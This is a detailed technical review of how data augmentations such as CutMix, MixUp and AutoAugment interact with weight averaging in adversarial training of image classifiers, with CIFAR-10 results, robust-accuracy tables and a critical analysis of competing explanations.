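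- $\lambda$ is the lowest total error that a single network from the family can reach on both kinds of data. A larger network can make it smaller.

The bound therefore combines overfitting, distribution shift and capacity. Addepalli and colleagues argue that distribution shift is a special problem in adversarial training. A network's deeper layers may represent a cat with washed-out colours much like an ordinary cat, but the pixels of the two images are very different. Because the attack works on pixels, it produces different perturbations for the two images, and the network trains on perturbations unlike those it will face at test time.

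The bound cannot establish this because the actual error can stay the same or fall while its maximum rises. The bound also concerns ordinary error, and Addepalli and colleagues conjecture that it extends to adversarial training.

They support the conjecture by measuring distances between sets of images with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the features that a standard pretrained network extracts from each set. Before any attack, the distance from the original images was 24.0 for pad-and-crop and 37.6 for AutoAugment. After an attack on both sets, the distances were 33.4 and 43.8. AutoAugment images are further away in both cases, but the attack narrowed the gap from 13.6 to 10.3, so these figures do not show that attacks make AutoAugment's shift relatively worse.

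#### The AutoAugment test

Addepalli and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and a 34-layer Wide ResNet with ten times the standard width. They trained each architecture once with pad-and-crop and flips, and once with AutoAugment followed by pad-and-crop and flips. They tested all four networks on both ordinary and AutoAugmented test images, using the GAMA attack. For the pad-and-crop networks, GAMA gave scores about 0.2 points higher than AutoAttack.

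| Network | Training augmentation | Clean | Robust | Robust, AutoAugmented test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Pad-and-crop | 82.41% | 50.00% | 37.07% |
| ResNet-18 | AutoAugment | 82.54% | 48.11% | 43.22% |
| Wide ResNet | Pad-and-crop | 86.71% | 55.58% | 40.83% |
| Wide ResNet | AutoAugment | 86.80% | 53.99% | 48.98% |

AutoAugment lowered robust accuracy on ordinary test images by 1.9 points for the ResNet-18 and 1.6 for the Wide ResNet, but barely changed clean accuracy. The drop is unlikely to be chance, at least for the ResNet-18, where three runs with pad-and-crop differed by only 0.12 points.

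The last column suggests that shift is only part of the problem. Under attack, a ResNet-18 trained with AutoAugment correctly classified 43.22% of AutoAugmented test images, the kind it trained on. It did almost five points better on ordinary test images. Its difficulty with augmented images suggests that the first term in the bound is high or that the network has too little capacity. A large shift would be more convincing as the main cause if the network had done well on augmented images and poorly on ordinary ones.

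### Loss of fine detail

Rebuffi and colleagues noticed that distance from the original image could not explain why MixUp did worse than Cutout and CutMix. They varied the patch width in Cutout and CutMix, with and without averaged weights, and found that large patches worked best, with a peak at 20 pixels. A square of this size covers 39% of the image if it lies entirely within it. MixUp, by contrast, worked best when its blends stayed close to one of the original images.

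They propose that augmentations for adversarial training need to preserve low-level features, such as edges, textures and the exact colours of neighbouring pixels. Cutout and CutMix replace one region and leave the rest of the image untouched, whereas MixUp changes nearly every pixel.

*The Power of Many* (2025) suggests a related reason for MixUp's weakness. Blending images may mainly add variety to their non-robust features, which are patterns that help a classifier predict the label but that an attacker can easily alter. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) recommends augmentations that densely cover the region close to the original image. This fits with MixUp working better with a small $\alpha$ but is harder to reconcile with 20-pixel patches. The paper's theory concerns robustness to unforeseen changes in the data generally, so it does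 not directly test either idea.

#### Testing single operations

Rebuffi and colleagues tested their proposal by restricting RandAugment to one operation at a time. They trained a Wide ResNet with each of 15 operations at strengths 3 and 5, and compared its robust accuracy on the validation images with the median for all operations at that strength. The median was 53.61% at strength 3 and 53.81% at strength 5. The table shows the difference from the median, in percentage points, for the most relevant operations.

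| Operation | Effect on the image | Strength 3 | Strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invert | turns it into a negative | −6.84 | −5.18 |
| Posterize | reduces the number of colour levels | −0.59 | −4.20 |
| Solarize | inverts only the bright values | −2.15 | +0.49 |
| Equalize | spreads brightness values evenly | +0.78 | +0.59 |
| Contrast | changes the contrast | +1.17 | +0.20 |
| Brightness | changes the brightness | +0.98 | +0.59 |

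With weight averaging, removing Invert, Posterize and Solarize from RandAugment raised robust accuracy from 55.46% to 56.51%. Some of RandAugment's usual operations therefore harm adversarial training.

It is less clear that loss of fine detail is the reason. The validation set had only 1,024 images, so each score has a sampling error of about 1.6 points. All the scores come from the same images, so the differences between them are somewhat more reliable than the individual scores, but most are still too small to interpret. Solarize hurt at the lower strength but not at the higher one, which looks like noise.

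Invert has by far the clearest effect, but inverting an image keeps its edges and most of its texture. Inverted images also look unlike any test image, so distribution shift explains the result at least as well. Posterize is a better test because it removes fine gradations of colour, and it did clear damage only at the higher strength. Equalize changes pixel values across the whole image, yet it scored slightly above the median.

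#### Can harmful operations become useful?

Addepalli and colleagues dispute that augmentations must preserve low-level features. On a ResNet-18, they got 46.42% robust accuracy with brightness changes and 46.54% with contrast changes, compared with 50.00% for pad-and-crop. Rebuffi and colleagues had found both operations harmless. The two groups used different networks and probably different strengths, so whether an operation does harm seems to depend on more than its type. Addepalli and colleagues also removed shearing, rotation and shifting from AutoAugment, which raised robust accuracy from 48.11% to 48.80%. Shifting leaves colours and textures almost intact, so the low-level hypothesis gives no reason to expect removing such operations to help.

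They then trained on two versions of each image, one with pad-and-crop and one with the heavier operation, with separate batch-normalisation layers (which rescale the signals inside a network) for each. Robust accuracy rose to 50.94% for brightness and 50.77% for contrast, both above the 50.00% for ordinary training with pad-and-crop. Addepalli and colleagues conclude that operations that change low-level features can be useful after all.

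The right comparison, however, is with the same scheme using pad-and-crop for both versions of each image. Addepalli and colleagues report two results for that setup, 51.30% in one experiment and 49.88% in another. If the higher figure is correct, brightness and contrast changes added nothing, and the gain came from training on two versions. Their scheme also includes weight averaging, which could account for some of the improvement. The results do show that brightness and contrast changes need not do the damage they do when applied alone.

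*Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (2024) reports a similar pattern without separate layers, on a version of CIFAR-10 in which some classes have far more images than others. Three operations each lowered robust accuracy when RandAugment applied no others, but still helped as part of the larger pool. The paper attributes this to the greater diversity of examples, in line with Li and Spratling's tests. If the three were harmful alone because they lost low-level detail, a rule that operations must preserve such detail would exclude them all.

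### Where the explanations make different predictions

If limited capacity is the main cause, the harm from an augmentation should shrink as the network grows. The harm was smaller on the larger of Li and Spratling's two networks. But in tests by Addepalli and colleagues, the harm from AutoAugment fell only from 1.9 points on a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million weights to 1.6 points on a Wide ResNet with 46.2 million. Limited capacity may explain failures on very small networks better than failures on the larger ones that most researchers use.

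If distribution shift is the main cause, including ordinary images in training should help networks of any size. Addepalli and colleagues tested this by using AutoAugment for half of every batch and pad-and-crop for the other half. On the ResNet-18, this restored robust accuracy to 50.01%, the same as with pad-and-crop alone. On the Wide ResNet, robust accuracy reached only 54.15%, barely above the 53.99% with AutoAugment alone. Distribution shift alone doesn't explain why the mix helped the smaller network more.

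Another way to separate shift from the other causes is to stop augmenting before training ends. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues tried this in ordinary training on CIFAR-10. Some augmentations that lowered test accuracy when used throughout training raised it when stopped early, compared with training without them. This would happen if variety had a lasting benefit and shift did only temporary harm. The same experiment is harder to interpret in adversarial training, because returning to light augmentation late in training could also bring back robust overfitting.

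Weight averaging is a further test, because it changes neither the size of the network nor the training images. If either makes a loss from AutoAugment unavoidable, the loss should remain when the weights are averaged. Addepalli and colleagues list their ResNet-18 pad-and-crop result among runs without weight averaging, and they probably trained the other three networks in the AutoAugment test the same way. Gowal and colleagues also found a small loss from AutoAugment, and they too seem not to have averaged the weights in their augmentation runs.

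With averaged weights, Rebuffi and colleagues got 55.68% robust accuracy from AutoAugment and 54.44% from pad-and-crop, a gain of 1.2 points. This is strong evidence that AutoAugment's images are neither too hard nor too unlike the test images to be useful. The comparison with Addepalli and colleagues' results is not controlled, because that group trained for 110 epochs instead of 400 and applied AWP to all its networks.

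## What changed when augmentation was combined with weight averaging?

In a March 2021 preprint, *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues reported clear gains from heavier augmentation. With weight averaging, a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 alone reached 57.50% robust accuracy using CutMix, compared with 54.44% using pad-and-crop. The preprint also covered training on artificially generated images, and the group later split it into two NeurIPS papers. The augmentation paper updated some results and added others.

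### Averaging without robust overfitting

In 2020, Gowal and colleagues found that weight averaging helped when training with pad-and-crop and made the exact stopping point less important. Another group suggested that averaging leads to weights around which the loss is flatter, and that this narrows the gap between training and test robustness. If so, averaging might be useful mainly for reducing robust overfitting, so Rebuffi and colleagues asked whether it would still help a network that did not overfit.

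To get such a network, they added the 500,000 images that Carmon and colleagues had collected. They trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with and without these images and tracked its robust accuracy under 40-step PGD. Robust accuracy did not fall with the extra images, but without them it began to fall shortly after the learning rate dropped, two thirds of the way through training.

Weight averaging helped both with and without the extra images. Without them, however, the averaged network still got worse after the learning rate dropped, though more slowly than the network without averaging. A running average gives old weights less and less influence, so the overfitted weights from late in training came to dominate it. With the extra images, the averaged network kept its robust accuracy and did better than the network without averaging.

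Rebuffi and colleagues therefore hypothesized that averaging helps more when robust accuracy holds steady during training. They compared an averaged network to an ensemble of its earlier versions, which works best when every version is good. Extra images are one way to keep robust accuracy steady, and heavier augmentation might be another. If so, the milder overfitting that Rice and colleagues had seen with Cutout and MixUp might become useful once the weights were averaged.

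### Testing the hypothesis

MixUp was a good first test because, without averaging, it did worse than pad-and-crop. Its best robust accuracy was clearly lower, but its robust accuracy did not decline late in training, whereas pad-and-crop's fell as soon as the learning rate dropped. If the best checkpoint determined the averaged network's performance, pad-and-crop should have stayed ahead with averaging.

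With weight averaging, MixUp overtook pad-and-crop. The averaged pad-and-crop network slowly lost robust accuracy after the learning rate dropped. The averaged MixUp network dipped briefly just after the drop, when the average combined very different weights, but otherwise kept improving until the end of training.

Rebuffi and colleagues then tried Cutout and CutMix. Without averaging, the best robust accuracy with either was about the same as with pad-and-crop, which agrees with the 2020 results for Cutout. Networks trained with Cutout still overfitted late in training, but those trained with CutMix did not, so under the hypothesis CutMix should gain more from averaging. CutMix did gain more, and its averaged network reached a higher robust accuracy than any of the others.

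The final scores, measured with stronger attacks, follow the same order. Averaging added 0.8 points with pad-and-crop and, according to the preprint by Rebuffi and colleagues, 2.05 points with Cutout. It added more with the two augmentations that had prevented the late decline, 3.14 points with CutMix and up to 5.79 with MixUp.

The hypothesis gave the correct ranking of the four augmentations, but it does not explain the result without augmentation. There, averaging raised robust accuracy from 42.27% to 49.74%, a gain of 7.5 points, even though a network trained this way should overfit the most. Steady robust accuracy therefore cannot be the only condition under which averaging helps a lot. A network that starts so low may also have more to gain.

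### The training recipe

Each training step in the recipe of Rebuffi and colleagues has four parts:

1. Augment the image $x$ and, for MixUp and CutMix, its label $y$. Call the results $x'$ and $y'$.
2. Attack the augmented image with ten steps of PGD to get a perturbation $\delta'$.
3. Update the network's weights to lower an adapted TRADES loss.
4. Update the averaged weights, with a decay rate of $\tau = 0.999$.

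The adapted loss is the TRADES loss with the augmented image and label in place of the originals:

$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x'),\,y'\big) + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_\theta(x'+\delta'),\, f_\theta(x')\big)$$

Suppose CutMix produces an image with the label 0.75 cat and 0.25 dog. The first term trains the network to predict those proportions. The second trains it to keep its prediction the same when the attacker perturbs the combined image.

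The paper's main text and appendix describe the attack differently. In the main text, PGD maximises the difference between the predictions on the attacked and unattacked images, as in ordinary TRADES. In a formula in the appendix, PGD instead pushes the prediction on the attacked image away from the label $y'$.

Training lasts 400 epochs, and the learning rate drops by a factor of ten after two thirds of them. Each batch has 512 images, so an epoch has just under 100 steps. At the decay rate used for averaging, weights from ten epochs earlier count a little over a third as much as the current ones. The 28-layer Wide ResNet took about two and a half hours to train on 32 cores of Google's TPU chips.

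Rebuffi and colleagues set aside 1,024 validation images and used 40-step PGD on them to choose the best checkpoint. They trained two networks for each setting and kept the one with the better validation score. For the final test, they ran two versions of AutoAttack's adaptive PGD with five restarts each, followed by MultiTargeted with ten restarts.

This recipe differs from the one Rice and colleagues used in its network, loss and training length, but these differences are unlikely to explain why augmentation was more effective. The runs without averaging used the same network, loss and number of epochs as the runs with it, and heavier augmentation still did not raise their best robust accuracy under PGD.

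Other details of the recipe may still be necessary. Addepalli and colleagues later trained networks with CutMix and concluded that, to benefit from it, it seemed important to use the Swish activation function, as Rebuffi and colleagues had, and to exempt the batch-normalisation layers from weight decay, which continually shrinks a network's weights. In one comparison, applying weight decay to those layers lowered robust accuracy from 49.18% to 36.36%.

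### Why augmentation comes before the attack

Rebuffi and colleagues found that attacking the original image first and then augmenting the result works significantly worse, although they give no figures. They attribute this to the augmentation destroying part of the perturbation, so that the network trains against a weaker attack.

Cutout weakens the attack most directly, because it erases the perturbation in the part of the image it covers. CutMix replaces part of the perturbation with part of one that PGD computed for a different image. MixUp scales down both images' perturbations and adds them. If $\lambda = 0.75$ and both attacks raised a colour value by 8/255, they contribute 6/255 and 2/255, so the blend keeps the full change of 8/255. If the attacks moved the value in opposite directions, only 6/255 − 2/255 = 4/255 remains. Augmenting first avoids these problems because PGD then computes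 the perturbation for the image that the network will train on.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022) compared the two orders on CIFAR-10 in *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus*. They trained a small ResNet-20 network for 120 epochs and tested it with 20-step PGD. Without any of the three augmentations, it had 74.91% clean accuracy and 42.13% robust accuracy.

| Augmentation | Clean, augment first | Clean, attack first | Robust, augment first | Robust, attack first |
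|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutout | 70.10% | 69.72% | 36.49% | 27.61% |
| MixUp | 62.66% | 73.98% | 40.89% | 39.87% |
| CutMix | 62.63% | 72.15% | 40.72% | 40.61% |

The order changed robust accuracy by almost nine points for Cutout, one point for MixUp and almost none for CutMix. This fits the explanation, because Cutout leaves part of the image unperturbed, while CutMix fills that part with another perturbed patch.

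For MixUp and CutMix, augmenting first also lowered clean accuracy by around ten points. These figures suggest that attacking first is better for CutMix, but the network was much smaller than a Wide ResNet and may have lacked the capacity to fit combined images under a full-strength attack. Under a second attack, CW, augmenting first had a clearer advantage, with CutMix reaching 48.35% robust accuracy compared with 44.14% when attacking first. However, PGD gave lower scores than CW for all these networks, so the PGD scores are the better estimate of their robustness.

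Huang and colleagues' results also help explain why Lamb and colleagues found in 2019 that blending images improved clean accuracy but not robustness. Lamb's group blended some images after attacking them, which may have weakened the perturbations the network trained against.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Rebuffi and colleagues compared the augmentations on a Wide ResNet-28-10, which has 28 layers, ten times the standard width and 36 million weights. All the networks in the table use weight averaging.

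| Augmentation | Robust accuracy | Gain over pad-and-crop (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pad-and-crop | 54.44% | – |
| RandAugment | 55.46% | 1.02 |
| MixUp | 55.62% | 1.18 |
| AutoAugment | 55.68% | 1.24 |
| RandAugment without three harmful operations | 56.51% | 2.07 |
| CutMix | 57.50% | 3.06 |
| CutMix with the reduced RandAugment | 58.09% | 3.65 |

The MixUp figure comes from the paper's appendix. The main text reports a gain of 0.91 points for MixUp, which implies a robust accuracy of about 55.35%.

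The gain from CutMix is far too large to be chance. In the preprint, Rebuffi and colleagues report that scores varied by only 0.39 points across ten networks trained with pad-and-crop and 0.24 points across ten trained with CutMix. MixUp's gain of about one point is less certain. The extra 0.59 points from adding RandAugment to CutMix also deserve some caution, because they come from the best of 12 combinations of strength and number of operations.

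The preprint and the NeurIPS paper report different results for AutoAugment and RandAugment. In the preprint, both raised clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy compared with pad-and-crop, even with weight averaging. In the NeurIPS paper, both raised robust accuracy by at least a point. The later paper describes a search over RandAugment settings and a modified implementation that keeps weak operations weak, which could explain the change for RandAugment. It gives no similar explanation for AutoAugment. The later figures are probably better, but the evidence that AutoAugment helps is weaker than the evidence for CutMix.

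Cutout, CutMix, RICAP and SmoothMix all did clearly better than MixUp. RICAP assembles an image from pieces of four others, and SmoothMix pastes in a patch with soft edges. All four techniques change the image in patches, and they also raised clean accuracy by an average of 1.54 points. Unlike a higher penalty weight in TRADES, patch-based augmentation therefore did not sacrifice clean accuracy for robustness on this network.

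The preprint suggests that CutMix does best because its images are more varied. Rebuffi and colleagues took 10,000 images from each augmentation and used a pretrained network to find the most similar image to each among CIFAR-10's training images, its test images and the other augmented images. If an augmentation added real variety, its images would resemble test images about as often as training images. The closest match was a training image for 95.9% of MixUp images, 94.2% of Cutout images and 84.0% of CutMix images. It was a test image for 4.5% of CutMix images and for well under 1% of the others. This may help explain CutMix's lead, but it does not explain why Cutout did better than MixUp, because the two are almost equal on this measure.

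#### Smaller and larger networks

CutMix raised robust accuracy on all six networks that Rebuffi and colleagues tried. In names such as Wide ResNet-34-20, the first number is the layer count and the second is the width as a multiple of the standard width. Each entry in the middle columns gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| Network | Pad-and-crop | CutMix | Change in clean (points) | Change in robust (points) |
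|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.12% / 50.52% | 80.57% / 52.28% | −2.55 | +1.76 |
| ResNet-34 | 84.68% / 52.52% | 83.35% / 54.80% | −1.33 | +2.28 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 84.32% / 54.44% | 86.09% / 57.50% | +1.77 | +3.06 |
| Wide ResNet-34-10 | 84.89% / 55.13% | 86.18% / 58.09% | +1.29 | +2.96 |
| Wide ResNet-34-20 | 85.80% / 55.69% | 87.80% / 59.25% | +2.00 | +3.56 |
| Wide ResNet-70-16 | 86.02% / 57.17% | 87.25% / 60.07% | +1.23 | +2.90 |

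CutMix lowered clean accuracy on the two smaller networks, and on the ResNet-18 this loss was larger than the gain in robust accuracy. This fits Li and Spratling's argument that small networks lack the capacity for harder images. The Wide ResNets improved in both clean and robust accuracy, but their gains did not grow steadily with size, so extra capacity seems to help mainly up to a certain size.

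The Wide ResNet-28-10 with CutMix had slightly higher robust accuracy than the 267-million-weight Wide ResNet-70-16 with pad-and-crop. Changing the augmentation therefore improved robust accuracy about as much as making the network seven times larger, and it added very little computation.

The largest network's 60.07% was a new record for CIFAR-10 without extra data. The previous record was 57.14%, set by a network of the same size that Gowal and colleagues trained in 2020. With the 500,000 extra images, CutMix helped the largest network but not the Wide ResNet-28-10.

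### Other attacks and datasets

Rebuffi and colleagues repeated the comparison, again with averaged weights, using an $\ell_2$ bound of 128/255 and on three other datasets, including TinyImageNet, a version of ImageNet with smaller pictures and fewer classes.

| Dataset and bound | Network | Robust, pad-and-crop | Robust, CutMix | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 72.56% | 76.12% | 3.56 |
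| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | Wide ResNet-70-16 | 74.50% | 76.66% | 2.16 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 28.75% | 30.50% | 1.75 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ | Wide ResNet-70-16 | 30.62% | 33.24% | 2.62 |
| SVHN, $\ell_\infty$ | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 56.83% | 57.32% | 0.49 |
| TinyImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 21.83% | 23.83% | 2.00 |

Clean accuracy rose in every case, and it rose most on CIFAR-100, where the larger network went from 59.65% to 65.76%. That network's robust accuracy under the full AutoAttack was 32.43%, about 0.8 points below the score in the table, which came from the mixture of attacks. The two evaluations agree less closely on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10.

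The gain on SVHN is small enough that it could be due to chance. Rebuffi and colleagues had expected little improvement there because photographs of house numbers often show several digits, which makes CutMix a poor fit. Even with weight averaging, the augmentation still has to suit the images.

### Checks for gradient masking

Croce and Hein had shown that PGD can fail when a network's gradients give it no useful direction, a problem known as gradient masking. Rebuffi and colleagues checked for it in several ways on the Wide ResNet-70-16 they had trained with CutMix.

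They first ran AutoAttack one stage at a time. Adaptive PGD with the cross-entropy loss left 62.65% of test images correctly classified, and the targeted version lowered this to 60.07%. FAB and Square Attack then found no further errors. The Square Attack result is the most informative because that attack doesn't use gradients, so it could have succeeded even if gradient masking had stopped the others.

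They also varied the number of PGD steps from 5 to 1,000 and found that robust accuracy stopped falling after about 50 steps. When they increased the allowed perturbation in stages up to 64/255, robust accuracy declined gradually, as it should if the attack is working. They also plotted the loss around two test images and found that it was smooth. Two images are too few to prove much, but together with the other checks, the plots make it unlikely that masking produced the gain.

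### The record in 2026

The scores from 2021 are now far below the best on CIFAR-10. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, listed a top score of 73.71% in April 2026, for a larger Wide ResNet trained with 300 million generated images. Nearly all of the highest-ranked entries rely on generated or external images.

Progress without extra or generated images has been much slower. The best RobustBench entry trained without them, a Wide ResNet-34-20 from a 2024 paper on data filtering, reached 58.09%. RobustBench lists the networks that Rebuffi and colleagues trained with extra or generated images, but not their 60.07% network, which used neither. Five years later, their result therefore still appears to be the highest published for CIFAR-10 without additional images.

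Much of that lead comes from network size. On the smaller Wide ResNet-34-10, Rebuffi and colleagues reached 58.09% with CutMix, close to the 58.04% and 57.81% of the two best RobustBench entries of that size. The 57.81% entry is from Addepalli and colleagues, who trained for far fewer epochs. On CIFAR-100, a Wide ResNet-34-10 trained with AutoAugment is listed on RobustBench at 32.52%, about the same as the 32.43% that Rebuffi and colleagues got from a much larger network.

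CutMix may not be the best augmentation in this setting either. According to *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), a scheme that Li and Spratling designed specifically for adversarial training gives higher robust accuracy than CutMix or AutoAugment without additional images. With a million generated images, however, none of the heavier augmentations tested in that paper did better than the usual light one.

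## Why does weight averaging gain from augmentation?

Rebuffi and colleagues compare an averaged network to an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions are combined. To work well, an ensemble needs accurate members that make different mistakes. There is good evidence that the versions of the network being averaged need to be accurate, but weaker evidence that averaging helps because they make different mistakes. Other explanations are that averaging reduces noise in the weights, finds weights around which the loss is flatter, or makes training less sensitive to individual images.

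### Averaging with light augmentation

Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, developed a form of weight averaging for ordinary training. They trained a network for most or all of the usual time, then continued with a learning rate that either stayed constant or repeatedly jumped up and fell. They saved the weights at regular intervals and used their plain average. This raised test accuracy by more than 1.3 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.4 points on CIFAR-10.

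Some developers already combined an exponential average, which gives recent weights more influence, with a falling learning rate. According to Izmailov and colleagues, this made little difference in ordinary training. DeepMind later used the same combination in adversarial training, where Gowal and colleagues measured a gain of 1.41 points in robust accuracy, compared with 1.11 points from replacing plain adversarial training with TRADES. The averaged network stayed near its peak for about 25 epochs, whereas the unaveraged one peaked only briefly after the second drop in the learning rate. Part of the gain may come from early stopping, which is less likely to miss a peak that lasts longer.

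In *Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2021) replaced the network's weights at the end of every epoch with the average over the last four epochs, then continued training from there. They also used a learning rate four times higher than normal. The best robust accuracy of a PreActResNet-18 under 10-step PGD rose from 53.01% to 56.08%, and to 58.56% when they also made misclassified training images three times as likely to appear. These gains do not come from averaging alone. The group tested only with PGD and CW, so the difference might be smaller under AutoAttack.

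A 2021 paper by Tianlong Chen and others combined weight averaging with distillation, in which a network learns to match the predictions of a "teacher" network. They started averaging at the first drop in the learning rate, just when robust overfitting begins, and used one adversarially trained teacher and one ordinary teacher. They considered both the averaging and the ordinary teacher essential. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports, however, that distillation from the adversarially trained teacher can reduce robust overfitting by itself with the right settings. It adds that the effect of averaging may depend strongly on the starting epoch and the decay rate.

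### How quickly old weights lose influence

The decay rate $\tau$ determines how much of training an exponential average covers. Ignoring the starting value, the average after step $t$ is

$$\theta'_t = (1-\tau)\sum_{k \ge 0} \tau^k\, \theta_{t-k}$$

Weights from $k$ steps ago therefore count $\tau^k$ times as much as the current ones, so their influence halves every $\ln(1/2)/\ln\tau$ steps. For $\tau = 0.999$, this half-life is 693 steps. Rebuffi and colleagues used batches of 512 images, which gave about 98 steps per epoch, so the half-life in their training was about seven epochs. With $\tau = 0.9925$, it would be 92 steps, or about one epoch.

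The same decay rate can cover very different amounts of training. Gowal and colleagues' basic setup used batches of 128 images, or about 391 steps per epoch, so $\tau = 0.999$ gives a half-life of less than two epochs.

In Rebuffi and colleagues' recipe, training continues for about 133 epochs after the learning rate drops, or almost 19 half-lives of the weight average. By the end, weights from before the drop make up about two millionths of the average. If the network overfits throughout those epochs, the average consists almost entirely of overfitted weights.

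*MEAT* (2024) proposes taking the median of each weight over earlier versions of the network, since a few abnormal values affect a median less than an average. But a median also fails when most versions are bad. An extreme case is catastrophic overfitting, which adversarial training with a fast one-step attack can cause. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge* (2023) found that averaging helped little in this case because almost every version late in training had already failed.

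### Why averaging weights resembles averaging predictions

Averaging the predictions of ten networks takes ten times as much computation at test time as using one. Izmailov and colleagues designed weight averaging partly to get a similar benefit from a single network. Weight averaging works when the networks' weights are close together, as they often are for versions from the same training run.

Suppose the average includes versions $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n$ with shares $a_1, \dots, a_n$ that add up to 1, and call the averaged weights $\bar\theta = \sum_k a_k\theta_k$. For a given image $x$, each version's output is approximately

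$$f_{\theta_k}(x) \approx f_{\bar\theta}(x) + J\,(\theta_k - \bar\theta)$$

where $J$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, evaluated at $\bar\theta$. Multiplying by the shares and adding up gives

$$\sum_k a_k f_{\theta_k}(x) \approx f_{\bar\theta}(x) + J\sum_k a_k(\theta_k-\bar\theta) = f_{\bar\theta}(x)$$

The last sum is zero because $\bar\theta$ is the average of the $\theta_k$. The network with averaged weights therefore makes roughly the same prediction as the ensemble. The error in this approximation grows with the square of the distance between the versions and with the curvature of the output.

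For example, suppose a network's output is the square of its only weight. Two versions with weights 1.0 and 1.2 have outputs of 1 and 1.44, which average 1.22. Their average weight, 1.1, gives an output of 1.21, which is almost the same. But versions with weights −1 and 1 both have an output of 1, while their average weight, 0, gives an output of 0.

Separately trained networks can make similar predictions with very different weights, like the −1 and 1 in this example, so averaging their weights can destroy what each has learned. Versions of a network from just before and just after a drop in the learning rate can also be too far apart to average well, which is why the averaged MixUp network briefly got worse at that point.

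Rebuffi and colleagues justify the approximation by saying that adversarially trained networks tend to be locally linear. However, local linearity often refers to how a network responds to small changes in the image, whereas the derivation requires the output to be nearly linear in the weights.

For robustness, the approximation also has to hold on attacked images. If it does, the attacker has to find one perturbation that defeats the average of all the versions, and a perturbation that fools one version may not fool the others. *Strength in Numbers* (2018), which tested ensembles of adversarially trained networks, also argues that errors can cancel only if the members' outputs differ.

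Hwang and colleagues describe why such ensembles are hard to train. Attacking each member separately never produces the best attack against the ensemble, but attacking the whole ensemble trains each member on weaker attacks and makes the members more alike. Averaging weights from one run mostly avoids this problem because an attack on the current network is also nearly the best attack on the averaged network.

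### Testing the ensemble explanation

Rebuffi and colleagues took three snapshots (saved versions) from one training run with CutMix, without weight averaging, and attacked each separately. The snapshots had about the same overall robust accuracy, but each misclassified, on average, 888 of the 10,000 test images while the other two both got those images right. Robust accuracy for CutMix without averaging was about 54.4%, which means roughly 4,560 errors, so about a fifth of each snapshot's errors were on images that both of the others got right.

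The snapshots differ, but the 888 errors overstate what averaging can gain, because an attacker can choose a new perturbation that works against the average. Averaging raised CutMix's robust accuracy by 3.14 points, or 314 images net. Rebuffi and colleagues do not report this count for pad-and-crop. Pad-and-crop snapshots may disagree just as much, in which case disagreement would not explain why CutMix gains more from averaging.

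They also tested ensembles directly by training two Wide ResNets separately, stopping both early and averaging their predictions. The table compares these ensembles with single networks.

| Augmentation | One network, no averaging | Two-network ensemble | One network, averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pad-and-crop | 53.66% | 55.69% | 54.44% |
| CutMix | 52.53% or 54.36% | 56.35% | 57.50% |

For pad-and-crop, Rebuffi and colleagues report that ensembling raises the score from 54.44% to 55.69%, a gain of 1.25 points. But elsewhere they give 54.44% as the score of a network with averaged weights. The members of the CutMix ensemble almost certainly did not use weight averaging, because the ensemble scored less than a single CutMix network that did. If the pad-and-crop members did not use it either, the ensemble should be compared with 53.66%, the score without weight averaging, and the gain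 is 2.03 points.

The CutMix comparison has a similar problem. The paper reports that the ensemble gains 3.82 points, which implies that a single network scored 52.53%. But the gain from weight averaging implies that the single network scored 54.36%, which would make the ensemble's gain only 1.99 points, almost the same as for pad-and-crop. The experiment shows that ensembles improve robustness, but it is weak evidence that CutMix makes networks more diverse.

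The decay-rate experiment is more convincing. With CutMix, robust accuracy kept rising as Rebuffi and colleagues increased the decay rate so that the average covered more of training. With pad-and-crop, it peaked at $\tau = 0.9925$, a half-life of one epoch, and then fell. They attribute the fall to averaging in too many versions of the model that had already overfitted.

Weights from before the drop in the learning rate could also contribute, since they are less robust and still make up half of an average with $\tau = 0.999$ seven epochs after the drop. By the time their share is negligible, a network trained with pad-and-crop has started to overfit. In either case, a long average works well only if robust accuracy stays high for a long time, as it does with CutMix.

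Rebuffi and colleagues used a decay rate of $\tau = 0.999$ for every augmentation in their main comparison. This rate suits CutMix but is too high for pad-and-crop. Choosing the best rate for each augmentation would probably narrow CutMix's lead of 3.06 points.

Hwang and colleagues tried to increase diversity, with mixed results. They drew a random sample of training images for each epoch, with repeats, so that different versions of the network would learn from different images. This lowered robust accuracy by 0.41 points, which they attribute to the network missing part of the data in each epoch. Sampling misclassified images more often raised it by 2.48 points, but this also makes the network train more on difficult images, so greater diversity may not explain the gain. A learning rate that repeatedly rose and fell, which Izmailov's group had used to find more varied weights, did worse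 than a constant one.

### Gains that the explanation does not predict

Weight averaging gave its largest gain, 7.5 points, without any augmentation, which is when the network overfits most. With pad-and-crop, the gain was 0.8 points. These results conflict with the explanation that averaging helps most when robust accuracy holds steady, which predicts the smallest gain without augmentation.

Gowal and colleagues' results with extra images also don't fit a simple rule that less overfitting means a larger gain from averaging. The 500,000 extra images prevent robust overfitting, yet averaging added only 0.73 points with them, about half its gain without them. This difference is small and could be partly due to chance.

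Weight averaging may gain from augmentation partly because it reduces noise in the weights. Each training step uses a small batch of images, so the weights keep moving even after the network has stopped improving. A lower learning rate makes these movements smaller, and averaging cancels some of them out.

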